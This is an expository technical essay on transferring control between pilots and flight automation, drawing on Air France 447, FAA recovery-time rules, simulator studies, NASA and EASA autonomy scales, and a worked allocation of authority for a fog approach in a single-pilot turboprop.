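At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the readings no longer agreed. The automatic thrust then disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode that lacks the usual protection against stalling.

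| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying says "I have the controls". |
| 2 s | The aircraft has rolled 8.4 degrees to the right with nobody touching the sticks. |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 s | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 13–20 s | The other pilot reads out system messages. None of them mentions unreliable airspeed. |
| 31 s | The airspeed on the left display becomes correct again. |
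| 42 s | The flight director bars reappear, set to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| 92 s | The other pilot takes the controls. The first takes them back almost at once without saying so. |
| 97 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
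| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end. |

The pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. In thin air it could sustain that climb only by losing speed. It reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell into the Atlantic with its nose still up and its engines working, killing everyone on board.

The pilot accepted control immediately, but the crew lacked an explanation for the handover. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, yet the crew saw only the consequences, such as the disconnections and the change of control mode. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An alarm for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

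Some of the equipment then made matters worse. The autopilot and automatic thrust stayed off until someone re-engaged them, but the flight director bars came back by themselves. The BEA thought the pilot had probably followed them, and questioned whether they should return automatically. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Later in the fall, lowering the nose made the readings valid and set the warning off again. At least twice, the pilot apparently responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

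It had also become unclear which pilot was in control. Neither could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick, and at one point both made inputs at once. The BEA found that leadership had passed to the more experienced copilot without either of them saying so.

The displays explain only part of what happened. The BEA called the first nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive, and neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Both had practised losing airspeed information in a simulator within the previous six months, but in a scenario without so many messages. The investigators considered the pilots' initial surprise normal for any crew.

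The certification analysis had rated the loss of airspeed as major and assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On this flight the same shock defeated both steps, which a designer could easily count as two defences. The shock acted as a common-cause failure in the crew, for which the BEA used a similar term, "common failure mode".

### How quickly pilots respond

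The US rule on autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, assumes that the pilot starts correcting a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time". The FAA guidance turns this into delays that test pilots must wait before they begin a recovery:

| Phase | Delay after recognising the failure |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
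| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

The time a pilot needs to recognize the fault is added to this. For a sudden fault, the FAA normally allows at least one second for recognition, so a recovery in cruise starts at least four seconds after the pilot could first have felt the fault. A slow fault takes longer to recognize, and the FAA accepts that a gentle sideways drift in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time.

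These figures describe how soon a pilot begins a recovery, on the assumption that it is the right one. The pilot of Air France 447 would have passed any test based on them because he took the controls at once, although his response was wrong. GAMA (2023), the trade association of business and light aircraft manufacturers, included pilot response time and assumptions about flight crews among twelve topics for its recommendations on cockpit design and certification.

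Experiments suggest that surprise affects how well pilots respond as well as how quickly. In a 2013 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues presented 18 airline pilots with a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly.

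Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported a similar result in 2017. They had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from a stall in a simulator, then gave each pilot one stall they expected and one they did not. More pilots had trouble following the procedure when the stall was a surprise, although they had practised it shortly before. In a later experiment by the same group, pilots trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with a new problem than pilots trained with predictable ones.

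The engine-fire test in the 2025 experiments on one-pilot cruise adds little here, because both pilots were already awake in the cockpit when the fire started.

None of these studies can supply the failure rate that a safety analysis needs. Even if all 20 pilots in an experiment respond correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of pilots who would not is about 14%. The studies do show that testing pilots who expect the failure is likely to overestimate how well pilots would respond to an unexpected one.

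### Warning the pilot before letting go

The advantage of abrupt disconnection is that it ends bad guidance at once. If an autopilot is steering towards high ground because of a false position, a pilot who sees the error wants it off immediately, so every airliner has a disconnect button on each pilot's control wheel or stick.

Eric Geiselman, an aviation researcher, and three colleagues argue against sudden autopilot disconnections that the pilot did not ask for. They studied the 2009 crashes of Air France 447 and a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo. In *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), Geiselman compares such a disconnection to a pilot who suddenly throws up both hands and tells the copilot, "Your Plane!" Regulations require a warning when the autopilot disconnects. Geiselman and his colleagues want the warning to come before the disconnection,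 and want the receiving pilot to acknowledge having control, as pilots do when they hand control to each other.

An early warning works well when trouble builds up slowly. Suppose ice is collecting unevenly on the wings. The autopilot holds more and more aileron to keep the wings level, and the pilots notice nothing because the aircraft flies straight. If the autopilot then reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft rolls. Under the FAA's remedy, which it calls "bark before bite", an alert should come early enough for the pilots to take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves, and the autopilot should preferably stay engaged until they do.

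There was no time for this on Air France 447. The first disturbance in the airspeed readings came about one second before the autopilot disconnected, so a warning could not have come much earlier. The only way to make the transfer less abrupt would have been for some part of the automation to keep flying without airspeed data.

That may have been feasible. The aircraft was in steady flight, and the inertial sensors that measured its attitude were still working. The airspeed was wrong for 29 seconds on the left display and for at most 61 seconds on the right. A simple mode that held pitch and thrust constant for about a minute, while displaying a warning that the airspeed was unreliable, would probably have kept the aircraft stable through the worst of the airspeed failure. The written procedure for pilots is similar.

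A graded return of this kind might run as follows:

1. The autopilot drops the function that needs the missing data and keeps the ones that don't.
2. The display shows the cause, what the autopilot is still doing and for how long it can continue.
3. A pilot takes the controls and presses a button to accept.
4. The autopilot releases the rest.

The simple mode may itself depend on something that has failed. Holding the thrust is harmless in level cruise but wrong if an engine is losing power, and holding a heading is safe over the ocean but not in a valley. The designer therefore also has to set conditions for the simple mode and decide what happens when they are not met.

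### Sharing control according to what is left

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, propose basing the timing on the aircraft's remaining control capacity. For each control, the capacity left is:

capacity left = 1 − |current command| / maximum command

An autopilot using 9 of an aileron's 12 degrees has 0.25 of its control capacity left. If the ice in the earlier example grows until the autopilot needs all 12 degrees, it has none left to counter a gust. In their first design, an alert tells the pilot to take over when a model of human perception detects a problem from how fast this remaining capacity is changing.

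Eraslan and colleagues tested the timing with 15 people, one of whom was a pilot. Each sat at a desktop screen, where an autopilot at first kept a ball, which stood for the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle. At 50 seconds the simulated aircraft abruptly became harder to control, and a sound signaled the participant to take over with a joystick.

| Alert | Delay after the failure | Average tracking error | Rise in error around the failure |
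|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
| Based on capacity | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |
| None (autopilot alone) | – | 478 | – |

Participants took about a second to respond in every case. Taking over at any point was better than leaving the autopilot in charge, and taking over early was better than taking over late. The capacity-based alert was not clearly better than the immediate one on overall error, because the two differed by only 6 and each figure has an uncertainty of about 15.

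The capacity-based alert did give a much smoother transfer by the measure in the last column, which compares the ten seconds after the failure with the ten seconds before. That measure puts the late alert at a disadvantage, because the autopilot was still flying for more than six of the ten seconds after the failure. In a milder version of the failure, with only three participants, the late alert gave a slightly smoother transfer than the capacity-based one.

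The participants also knew that an alert would come and had nothing else to do, unlike a crew surprised at night. The experiment supports warning pilots before the autopilot runs out of control movement, but it does not show exactly when to warn them. A warning based on remaining control movement would not have helped Air France 447, because the aircraft had plenty left when it lost its airspeed data.

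In a second design by Eraslan and colleagues, the autopilot stays in control throughout. The pilot watches the remaining capacity and gives the autopilot two numbers, one for how far to ease off its commands and one for how badly the failure has weakened the controls. This avoids a sudden takeover, but if the pilot misjudges the damage, the autopilot will use a wrong number.

### When it is too late to hand back

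Below a certain height near the ground, it is safest not to transfer control at all. Engineers distinguish two kinds of automatic landing system by what happens after a failure.

A fail-passive system disconnects without disturbing the flight path and leaves the aircraft in trim, but does not finish the landing, so the pilot must land by hand or go around. Airlines therefore use such systems only where the pilot will see the runway before touchdown, typically by a decision height of about 50 feet. At a normal rate of descent, an aircraft at that height is about four seconds from the ground.

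A fail-operational system has enough independent channels to complete the landing after one of them fails. If a channel fails above the alert height, often 100 or 200 feet, the crew goes around or continues to a higher minimum, because another failure could leave the aircraft without guidance. If a channel fails below that height, the remaining channels finish the landing. Designers commonly withhold the warning until after touchdown, because a crew that reacted to it would abandon working guidance to go around a few feet above the runway.

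The logic rests on how little time remains. From 100 feet the aircraft needs about eight seconds to reach the ground. If one channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails in those eight seconds is:

(8 / 3,600) × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

With a single fail-passive channel, the pilot would therefore have to take over in the last 100 feet on about one landing in 4.5 million. If a second channel can complete the landing and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in those eight seconds is about five in 100 trillion. But if 1% of failures disable both channels, the chance rises to about two in a billion, and shared causes again account for nearly all of the risk.

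Before an automatic landing, some Boeing aircraft show "LAND 3" when the system is fail-operational and "LAND 2" when it is only fail-passive. This display is part of the transfer of control, because pilots need to know whether they would have to take over if the system failed.

### Aircraft with no pilot aboard

A remote operator can take over many navigation functions, but few that need a fast response, because commands and images take time to travel between the operator and the aircraft. Over a geostationary satellite link, the signal covers about 36,000 kilometres four times before the operator sees the result of a command, which takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. Video compression and other processing can bring the total delay above one second.

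Suppose the total delay is 1.2 seconds and the aircraft is rolling back from a bank at 10 degrees a second. If the operator stops the roll when the picture shows the wings level, the aircraft will roll 12 degrees past level. The operator sees this late, corrects again and overshoots the other way.

This delay is too long for direct stick control but hardly matters in the slower guidance and navigation loops. An operator can safely change the altitude, route or destination, or order the aircraft to circle, while the onboard autopilot keeps the wings level. For years, the US Air Force had crews near the runway take off and land its larger drones over a direct radio link, then pass them to distant crews who flew them by satellite.

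Each of those exchanges is another transfer that can fail. In April 2006, a pilot was flying a US border patrol Predator B from a ground station when the control console froze. The pilot switched to a second console without first matching its lever positions to those on the first. A lever that had been adjusting the camera on the second console now controlled the engine, and its position cut off the fuel. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. It crashed near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. The NTSB found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for switching consoles. A design that blocked the transfer until the levers matched would have caught the mistake.

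The Nogales pilot had also deliberately cut the link so that the aircraft would start its automatic lost-link plan and climb, but it could not climb because the engine had stopped. A lost-link plan sets out what the aircraft does when it receives no signal from the operator for a set time. For example, it may continue to a certain point, circle there and then return to land. In the United States, the aircraft also transmits the code 7400 so that controllers know nobody is commanding it.

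The fallback has to be aboard because the aircraft can't reach a fallback on the ground when the link is lost. Suppose the navigation system fails once in 100,000 hours and the link is unavailable for one hour in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100 million hours. But the same jamming can block both satellite positioning and the radio link. If such jamming causes only 1% of navigation failures, the aircraft loses both navigation and the link about once in ten million hours.

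An onboard fallback for this case has to navigate by inertial unit or camera instead of satellite position. It also needs a route that stays clear of high ground even after some drift, and a place to come down where few people could be hurt. Someone has to update the plan during the flight, because a straight line home that was safe at take-off may cross a mountain an hour later.

Designers should plan for the link's return as carefully as for its loss. If control goes back to the operator automatically, it may do so while the operator is looking away or the levers are in the wrong positions. The aircraft should keep following its plan until the operator has checked its state and accepted control. This also gives air traffic controllers a predictable flight path.

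### Testing a transfer

For certification tests, the FAA asks that the failure be introduced at the most critical combination of weight, balance, altitude, speed, flaps and thrust, with automatic thrust on or off, whichever is worse. The test pilot waits out the assumed delay, then has to return the aircraft to a normal attitude without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force. The test shows whether a prompt and correct recovery would work, but because the test pilot knows what is about to happen, it cannot show whether a line crew would make one.

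A second kind of test needs ordinary crews who have not been told which failure is coming, or whether there will be one. The worst moment for a failure may be different for the crew than for the aircraft, and could be during a radio call, just after a change of mode, or ten minutes after the captain has left the cockpit. The simulator should produce every alert that the real failure would set off, including false ones. Some sessions should contain no failure, since crews soon learn to expect failures in a simulator.

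The designers should write down the pass criteria before the first session, so that nobody can explain away a poor result afterwards. For the loss of an autopilot in cruise, they might require that:

- one pilot is flying within four seconds, and both pilots agree on which one;
- the aircraft stays within 300 feet of its altitude and banks less than 30 degrees;
- the crew either identifies the failed function within 30 seconds or reaches a safe state without doing so;
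- if nobody responds within ten seconds, the fallback flies as specified.

A particular failure can surprise a crew only once, so each test of that failure needs a new crew. If 59 crews all pass, the designer has 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of crews would fail. For equipment that fails once in 100,000 hours, a 5% rate of mishandling would mean a catastrophe every two million hours, which is 500 times the allowed rate. The designer would need about 30,000 crews, all passing, to show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 would fail. Although simulator tests can expose a bad transfer, they therefore cannot prove that a transfer is reliable enough to depend on when a failure could be catastrophic.

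Airlines can also gather evidence from autopilot disconnections that surprise crews in service. When the BEA studied earlier flights that had lost airspeed information in cruise, it found that crews had never applied the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and that almost all of those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Because those flights landed safely, the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators concentrated on replacing the airspeed probes and assumed that the existing procedure was sufficient protection. Recorded data from such flights can show whether crews respond as the safety analysis assumes, if someone checks the crew's response as well as the fault.

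## Setting a level of authority for each function, with a worked allocation

No single level of authority suits every navigation function, because the functions differ too much in how fast they can go wrong and how well they can be tested. A computer may be the best choice to fly the last five seconds of a landing in fog but a poor choice to decide where to land. Designers therefore need a way to set a level for each function and justify it to a regulator.

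### NASA's scoring method

In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) developed such a method for spacecraft. They were building a prototype flight manager for NASA's proposed Orbital Space Plane. This program would monitor a flight and replan it when something went wrong. They wanted to know how much autonomy each function should have before they built it, but most of the research they found tested how intelligent a finished system was or assumed that complete autonomy was the goal.

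Engineers using the method first sort functions into four types: observe, orient, decide and act. The names come from US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of human decision-making, and they correspond closely to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Each type has its own eight-level scale, shortened here:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human gathers all data | Human does all analysis | Human ranks the options | Only the human can act |
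| 2 | Human, with computer as backup | Human, with computer as backup | Human, with computer as a tool | Human, with computer as backup |
| 3 | Computer displays everything unfiltered | Computer predicts, human interprets and backs it up | Both rank, human's ranking comes first | Computer acts once the human approves |
| 4 | Computer displays everything and highlights what matters | Computer predicts, human interprets | Both rank, computer's ranking comes first | Computer acts after a fixed time for a veto |
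| 5 | Computer displays only filtered data | Computer interprets, with human as backup | Computer ranks and shows all results and reasons | Computer acts after a veto time that depends on the situation |
| 6 | Computer also prioritises the data | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a short list with reasons | Computer acts and reports; human can override afterwards |
| 7 | Computer shows only that it is working | Computer shows results only when relevant | Computer shows a short list without reasons | As level 6, but computer reports only when necessary |
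| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer acts with no human involvement |

Next, designers, programmers and operators answer 35 questions about the function, most of them on a five-point scale. A spreadsheet converts the answers into two limits. The trust limit depends on factors such as how likely the function is to face a situation it wasn't designed for, and whether a person could tell when to override the computer and then find a better answer. The cost-benefit limit depends on the time available, the expected lines of code, the workload saved and how boring the task is for a person.

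The lower of two limits, trust and cost-benefit, sets a function's level of authority. If users don't trust a cheap system, designers should hold its authority at the trust limit or raise that limit through tests and training. If users trust a system that costs too much for what it adds, designers should hold its authority at the cost-benefit limit or find a cheaper way to build the system.

Proud and colleagues scored 137 functions of the space plane. Taking the lower limit for each function, the averages are:

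| Phase | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Ascent | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Orbit | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | – |
| Entry | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Functions scored highest during ascent, when there is the least time. Trust was the lower limit for 21 of the 23 ascent functions, so the engineers saw a benefit in automating those functions further than they expected users to accept. Carrying out an escape from the launch pad scored 6.63, while choosing a landing site during entry scored 3.75.

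Proud and colleagues also reported that decide functions tended to score lowest, which they attributed to NASA's habit of leaving decisions to people. In their figures, decide functions scored lower than orient and act functions, but observe functions averaged lower still in every phase except orbit, where observe and decide were almost equal. However, 29 of the 30 observe functions have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which looks more like a cap in the spreadsheet than 29 separate judgements. Level 4 is the highest level at which a person still sees all the data.

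The engineers acknowledged that the answers are subjective and suggested averaging those of several people with different backgrounds. They called their scale for lines of code arbitrary because it came from a few conversations with colleagues. They had also not calibrated the spreadsheet, so a score of 5 did not necessarily mean autonomy level 5. The scores could show only that one function should probably have more autonomy than another.

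### A separate limit for severity

For aircraft, the method's treatment of severity is a bigger problem. Two of the 35 questions cover how critical the function is to the safety of the vehicle and its crew, and both count towards the cost-benefit limit. Questions about code and boredom count towards the same limit, so a function that could destroy the aircraft might still score high because it is cheap to build and dull to do by hand. No trust question covers how bad a wrong output would be.

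A designer can fix this by adding a third limit, the highest level at which the function, its monitor and its fallback together meet the failure rate allowed for their severity class. Severity can also set a minimum. If a person would act too late to prevent a catastrophe, the level has to be high enough for the computer to act alone:

lowest level that acts in time ≤ chosen level ≤ lowest of the trust, cost-benefit and severity limits

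When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level is acceptable. The designer has to improve the evidence, find more time or rule out the operation, for example by prohibiting landings in thick fog.

### Human oversight at each EASA level

EASA's scale classifies systems that use AI by how far people stay in charge of them. The table combines the levels EASA presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 with the finer divisions in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in 2024.

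| Level | What the system does | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | No direct interaction with the user |
| 1A, 1B | Supplies information (1A) or helps with decisions (1B) | The human takes every decision and action |
| 2A | Chooses and carries out actions under direction | The human can intervene in every decision and action at any time |
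| 2B | Also shares decisions and redivides tasks during the flight | As 2A |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | The human monitors remotely and overrides only when safety requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None |

The user remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2. EASA acknowledges that Level 3 will need new thinking about who is accountable, because authority passes to the system.

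Unlike the NASA method, EASA handles severity separately from authority. Under the 2024 guidance, it will initially reject any application in which a learned component needs one of the two strictest assurance levels, which are for components whose errors could contribute to catastrophic or hazardous failures. Manufacturers can normally claim a lower assurance level for a component when an independent one backs it up, but EASA does not yet allow this for learned components. These restrictions apply even at Level 1, which is sensible because a wrong position on a map display can still lead a pilot to fly into a hill.

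The phrase "at any time" in Level 2 is the scale's weak point. During an automatic landing in fog, a pilot can disconnect the autopilot but can't see the runway and has only a few seconds to act. EASA told the regulators that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. By that test, the last seconds of such a landing are closer to Level 3A than to Level 2A, even with a pilot aboard.

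### What a level leaves out

A level describes one function at a time, and critics of such scales argue that this hides how people and machines depend on each other. Suppose a monitor rejects the satellite position during an approach. The terrain warning loses the position it relies on, and the pilot has to switch to other guidance while talking to a controller and watching the height. The pilot can end up with too much to do at once even if the level for each function is sensible.

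In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. Critics of the levels would rather begin with what the operator and the computer need from each other, and when.

Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, object on more practical grounds that methods for dividing work between people and machines assume designers have data on how well people will perform. They cite a 1985 review that found a "general weakness of applicability" in these methods, because the data would have to be extensive and calibrated to the new design. For example, before an aircraft enters service, its designer rarely knows what share of misleading outputs the crew will miss.

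These objections are strong when a designer chooses a level and stops there, but weaker when the designer uses levels as a short record of who decides and who acts, and then checks the connections between functions.

### The cost of responsibility without authority

Researchers have measured the mismatch between authority and responsibility, which occurs when one party performs a function and another is responsible for the result. The responsible party then has to monitor the work, but the design seldom includes that monitoring.

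Amy Pritchett began a project at Georgia Tech to count such mismatches for NASA. Johnson's final report, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, describes a simulated pilot flying an airliner's arrival and approach to Los Angeles under four divisions of work. The team counted the functions that automation performed while the pilot remained responsible for them, and then the monitoring actions that those functions created during each flight.

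| Division of work | Mismatched functions | Pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' instructions go straight to the flight computer | 3 | 543 |
| Pilot enters the instructions into the flight computer | 2 | 544 |
| Computer follows the route, pilot manages the descent | 1 | 902 |
| Pilot sets each heading, speed and altitude | 0 | 773 |

The half-automated design created the most work, because the pilot had to operate some functions and monitor the rest. The most and least automated designs did not differ significantly in the number of actions or the total time those actions took. Automation had mostly replaced flying with monitoring. No design was best in all conditions. The two most automated designs broke more altitude and speed restrictions when the descent began late, and fewer in an unexpected tailwind.

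When the team limited the simulated pilot to three tasks at once, it left much of the monitoring undone. This result follows from the team's assumption that monitoring has a lower priority than other tasks, but Wiener and Curry also warned that busy crews stop monitoring first. The zero in the table also depends on the assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for holding its own heading, speed and rate of descent. If the pilot were responsible for those too, every design would have mismatches.

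Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, simulated three aircraft and a controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. They combined five ways of dividing the work with five ways of dividing responsibility. The division of responsibility affected each person's total workload more than the division of work did. This result is partly built into the model, because the responsible party instantly checks every action by someone else. Even so, a designer who gives a task to a computer but leaves the pilot responsible for it should expect to save less of the pilot's time than the task used to take.

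A journal article from the Georgia Tech work, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, notes that researchers can also take these measures in realistic simulators with real pilots or during actual flights.

### Five functions on one approach

The allocation below, including its times and probabilities, is illustrative. A nine-seat turboprop with one pilot is approaching a runway in fog at 120 knots, with high ground nearby. A computer calculates the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial data, and the aircraft uses that position to steer to touchdown. Its ILS receiver provides an independent check. All the software is conventional. Because the aircraft lands in fog as an airliner does, the example uses the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

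| Function | Worst failure | Time available | Evidence available | Human fallback | Level | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating position | Aircraft leaves its path and hits the ground | 12 seconds on final approach | Long service record, mostly without spoofing | Follow the ILS beams or climb away | Orient 6 | Pilot can switch off any source |
| Detecting bad position data | A false position goes unnoticed | 6 seconds | Trials with deliberately inserted faults | Occasional checks of height against distance | Act 6 | Pilot can reject more sources but not restore one during the approach |
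| Choosing a diversion airport | Runway unusable, with fuel for one approach | 5 minutes or more | Calculation easy to test, data hard to guarantee | Pilot, helped by a controller | Decide 3 | Pilot's choice comes first |
| Avoiding terrain | No climb before a ridge | 25 seconds from the warning | Long record for warnings, little for automatic climbs in passenger aircraft | Pilot climbs when warned | Act 5 | Pilot can cancel with a switch |
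| Guiding the flare and touchdown | Aircraft lands beside the runway or too hard | Under 5 seconds from 50 feet | Long record in airliners, little in small aircraft | None in fog | Act 7 | Pilot can order a go-around |

All five worst failures are catastrophic, so the differences between the levels come from the other columns.

**Position.** The computer has to combine satellite and inertial data because no pilot can do it many times a second. At Orient level 6, it shows the pilot all its results, including which sources it is using and how far they disagree. The pilot must be able to switch off a satellite receiver that gives false positions, which crews cannot fully do on some current aircraft.

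**Bad data.** In the earlier example of a three-degree error with a 40-metre margin, the aircraft drifts about 21 metres while the pilot reacts and corrects. That leaves 19 metres, or six seconds, to detect the error.

A lone pilot who is also flying the approach can't be expected to do that, so the monitor rejects a bad source without the pilot's confirmation. If the satellite position and the ILS disagree, the inertial unit helps show which one changed, because it drifts by only about five metres in ten seconds. The override works in one direction because, during most of the approach, rejecting a good source leads at worst to a go-around, while restoring a bad one could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

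Choosing a **diversion airport** is the easiest of the five functions to automate. A program can rank airports by distance, weather, fuel and runway length, and emergency autoland systems already choose one without help. The designer could set Decide at 8 but chooses 3, because the pilot has several minutes to check the choice and may know of something missing from the database, such as a runway closure announced an hour ago.

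Suppose that one flight in 500 diverts, out-of-date data lead the computer to an unsuitable airport in one diversion in 1,000, and one in 100 of those cases ends in a crash:

1/500 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 2 in 100 million flights

For a one-hour flight, that is 20 times the limit. A pilot who catches 95% of the bad recommendations reduces it to the limit of one in a billion.

The calculation leaves out good recommendations that a pilot might reject. If the pilot swaps a good airport for a bad one in about one diversion in 1,000, the whole benefit disappears. In EASA's simulator research, a lone pilot handling a medical emergency chose the wrong airport. The computer should also check the pilot's choice, and warn the pilot if there is too little fuel or the runway is too short.

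**Terrain.** As in the earlier ridge example, a computer that needs about 17 of the 25 seconds of warning can give the pilot the other eight to respond or refuse. This is Act 5, not Act 4, because the wait depends on the speed and the ridge. The computer may climb only if the radio altimeter or another independent source confirms the danger. Otherwise it only warns the pilot.

**Flare and touchdown.** The pilot cannot see the runway and would be too slow to take over, so the computer has to act alone, which makes the minimum Act 6. The example uses Act 7 so that the computer can hold back the warning of a failed channel until after touchdown. This level would need two independent channels. If the manufacturer cannot show that the channels are independent, the maximum falls below the minimum, and the pilot must climb away unless the runway is in sight by 200 feet.

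### The same approach with no pilot aboard

Now suppose that the pilot moves to a ground station and supervises the aircraft over a satellite link with a delay of about a second. Three of the five levels change:

| Function | Pilot aboard | No pilot aboard | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating position | Orient 6 | Orient 6 | A second onboard system that can guide the aircraft |
| Detecting bad position data | Act 6 | Act 6 | An automatic go-around if the remaining sources are not good enough |
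| Choosing a diversion airport | Decide 3 | Decide 3 with a link, Decide 8 without | Airports that the operator approved in advance |
| Avoiding terrain | Act 5 | Act 6 | Automatic notice of the climb to controllers |
| Guiding the flare and touchdown | Act 7 | Act 8 | Independent channels for every landing, even in clear weather |

The first two levels stay the same because the computer was already doing the work, but the fallback is no longer a pilot who can follow the ILS by hand.

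The diversion row depends on the link. If the link is down in only one diversion in 1,000, the computer's occasional solo choices add almost nothing to the risk. But jamming might cause the diversion and block the link as well. If the computer is alone in one diversion in ten, and a remote pilot catches 95% of the bad choices in the rest, the risk is:

0.1 × 2 in 100 million + 0.9 × 1 in a billion = 2.9 in a billion flights

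That is nearly three times the limit. Out-of-date data cause the problem. Restricting the computer to a short list of airports addresses this, because the operator checks the list before take-off and updates it during the flight.

For terrain, waiting no longer makes sense, because a remote pilot would see the ridge late, if at all. Removing the pilot also strengthens the case for automatic climbs, because a warning that nobody can act on prevents no crashes. At the earlier rates of one real emergency in ten million flights and one false order in 10,000, automatic climbs would prevent nearly one crash in ten million flights and cause 1,000 unnecessary climbs. They are worth having if fewer than about one in 1,000 of those unnecessary climbs ends in a crash, compared with one in 5,000 when a pilot is aboard to respond to warnings.

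If these functions used AI, the aircraft would be at EASA's Level 3, where the rules are least developed. EASA's only guidance for that level is in its June 2026 draft. Unmanned Airspace (2025) reported that EASA's proposed rule is meant to prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2. The severity limit in EASA's 2024 guidance would also rule out using a neural network for the flare, because an error there could be catastrophic.

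### Tracing failures across the allocation

The table shows the functions one by one, so the next check is to follow failures from one to another. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose five steps that designers can take before building anything:

1. Draw what the person and the machine do in separate lanes.
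2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each point. The machine's output might be inaccurate, for example, or change too easily, or take too long to understand.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through both lanes.

The analysts' invented example is an AI assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If controllers cannot understand a recommendation in time, they may start to ignore the assistant, or may follow it without understanding. Tracing backwards, the analysts find two possible causes: data at the edge of what the system was designed for, and a landing order that changes with every small change in the input.

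The turboprop's diversion function could fail in the same way. Suppose two airports are almost equally good, and each wind update reverses their order. The pilot may stop looking at the ranking, or take whichever airport is ranked first when time runs short. One remedy is to change the order only when the second airport would leave at least five more minutes of fuel than the first.

The risk of slow spoofing creates a more serious connection. If a false signal pulls the position sideways by 0.3 metres a second, the monitor may classify the movement as inertial drift, which can reach 0.5 metres a second. After two minutes the aircraft is 36 metres off, close to the edge of its margin. The pilot's map and the terrain computer use the same false position, so the displays agree, and only the ILS shows the error. A landing in fog therefore requires a working ILS, even though the aircraft doesn't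 steer by it. If the airport's ILS is out of service, the permitted levels of authority have to fall.

Larwood and colleagues present their method as an addition to existing ones. They demonstrate it but don't test how many failures it finds that an ordinary safety analysis would miss. For the turboprop, it is useful because it makes the designer examine what happens after the monitor or the pilot receives a wrong input.

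### Checking who is answerable

The designer can then look for cases where someone has responsibility without authority. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* proposes marking the points where someone can choose between actions and the points where someone identifies the consequences.

If the turboprop's pilot is responsible for the whole flight, that responsibility doesn't match the pilot's authority over position, bad data and the flare. The pilot can manage the mismatch over position by climbing away when the sources disagree. The designer must not count the pilot's monitoring as a safeguard against bad data, because six seconds is too short for it to work.

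The flare is different because the pilot has no information for judging the computer's work. It would be fairer to hold the pilot responsible for the decision to continue below 100 feet, and the manufacturer and the airport responsible for the guidance after that. The same problem arises in the diversion row when there is no pilot aboard. A remote pilot cannot reasonably answer for an airport that the computer chose while the link was down, but the operator can answer for the list of airports the computer chose from.

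### Releasing authority in stages

Some of the figures in the allocation are guesses until the aircraft flies. Releasing authority in stages lets the manufacturer check them while a person can still correct the computer. For the automatic climb, the stages might be:

1. The computer records when it would have climbed, and the pilot receives only the usual warning.
2. The computer can climb by day in clear weather, when the pilot can see whether the ridge is really there.
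3. It can also climb at night and in cloud, but only in regions with little satellite interference.
4. It can climb everywhere that an independent source confirms the danger.

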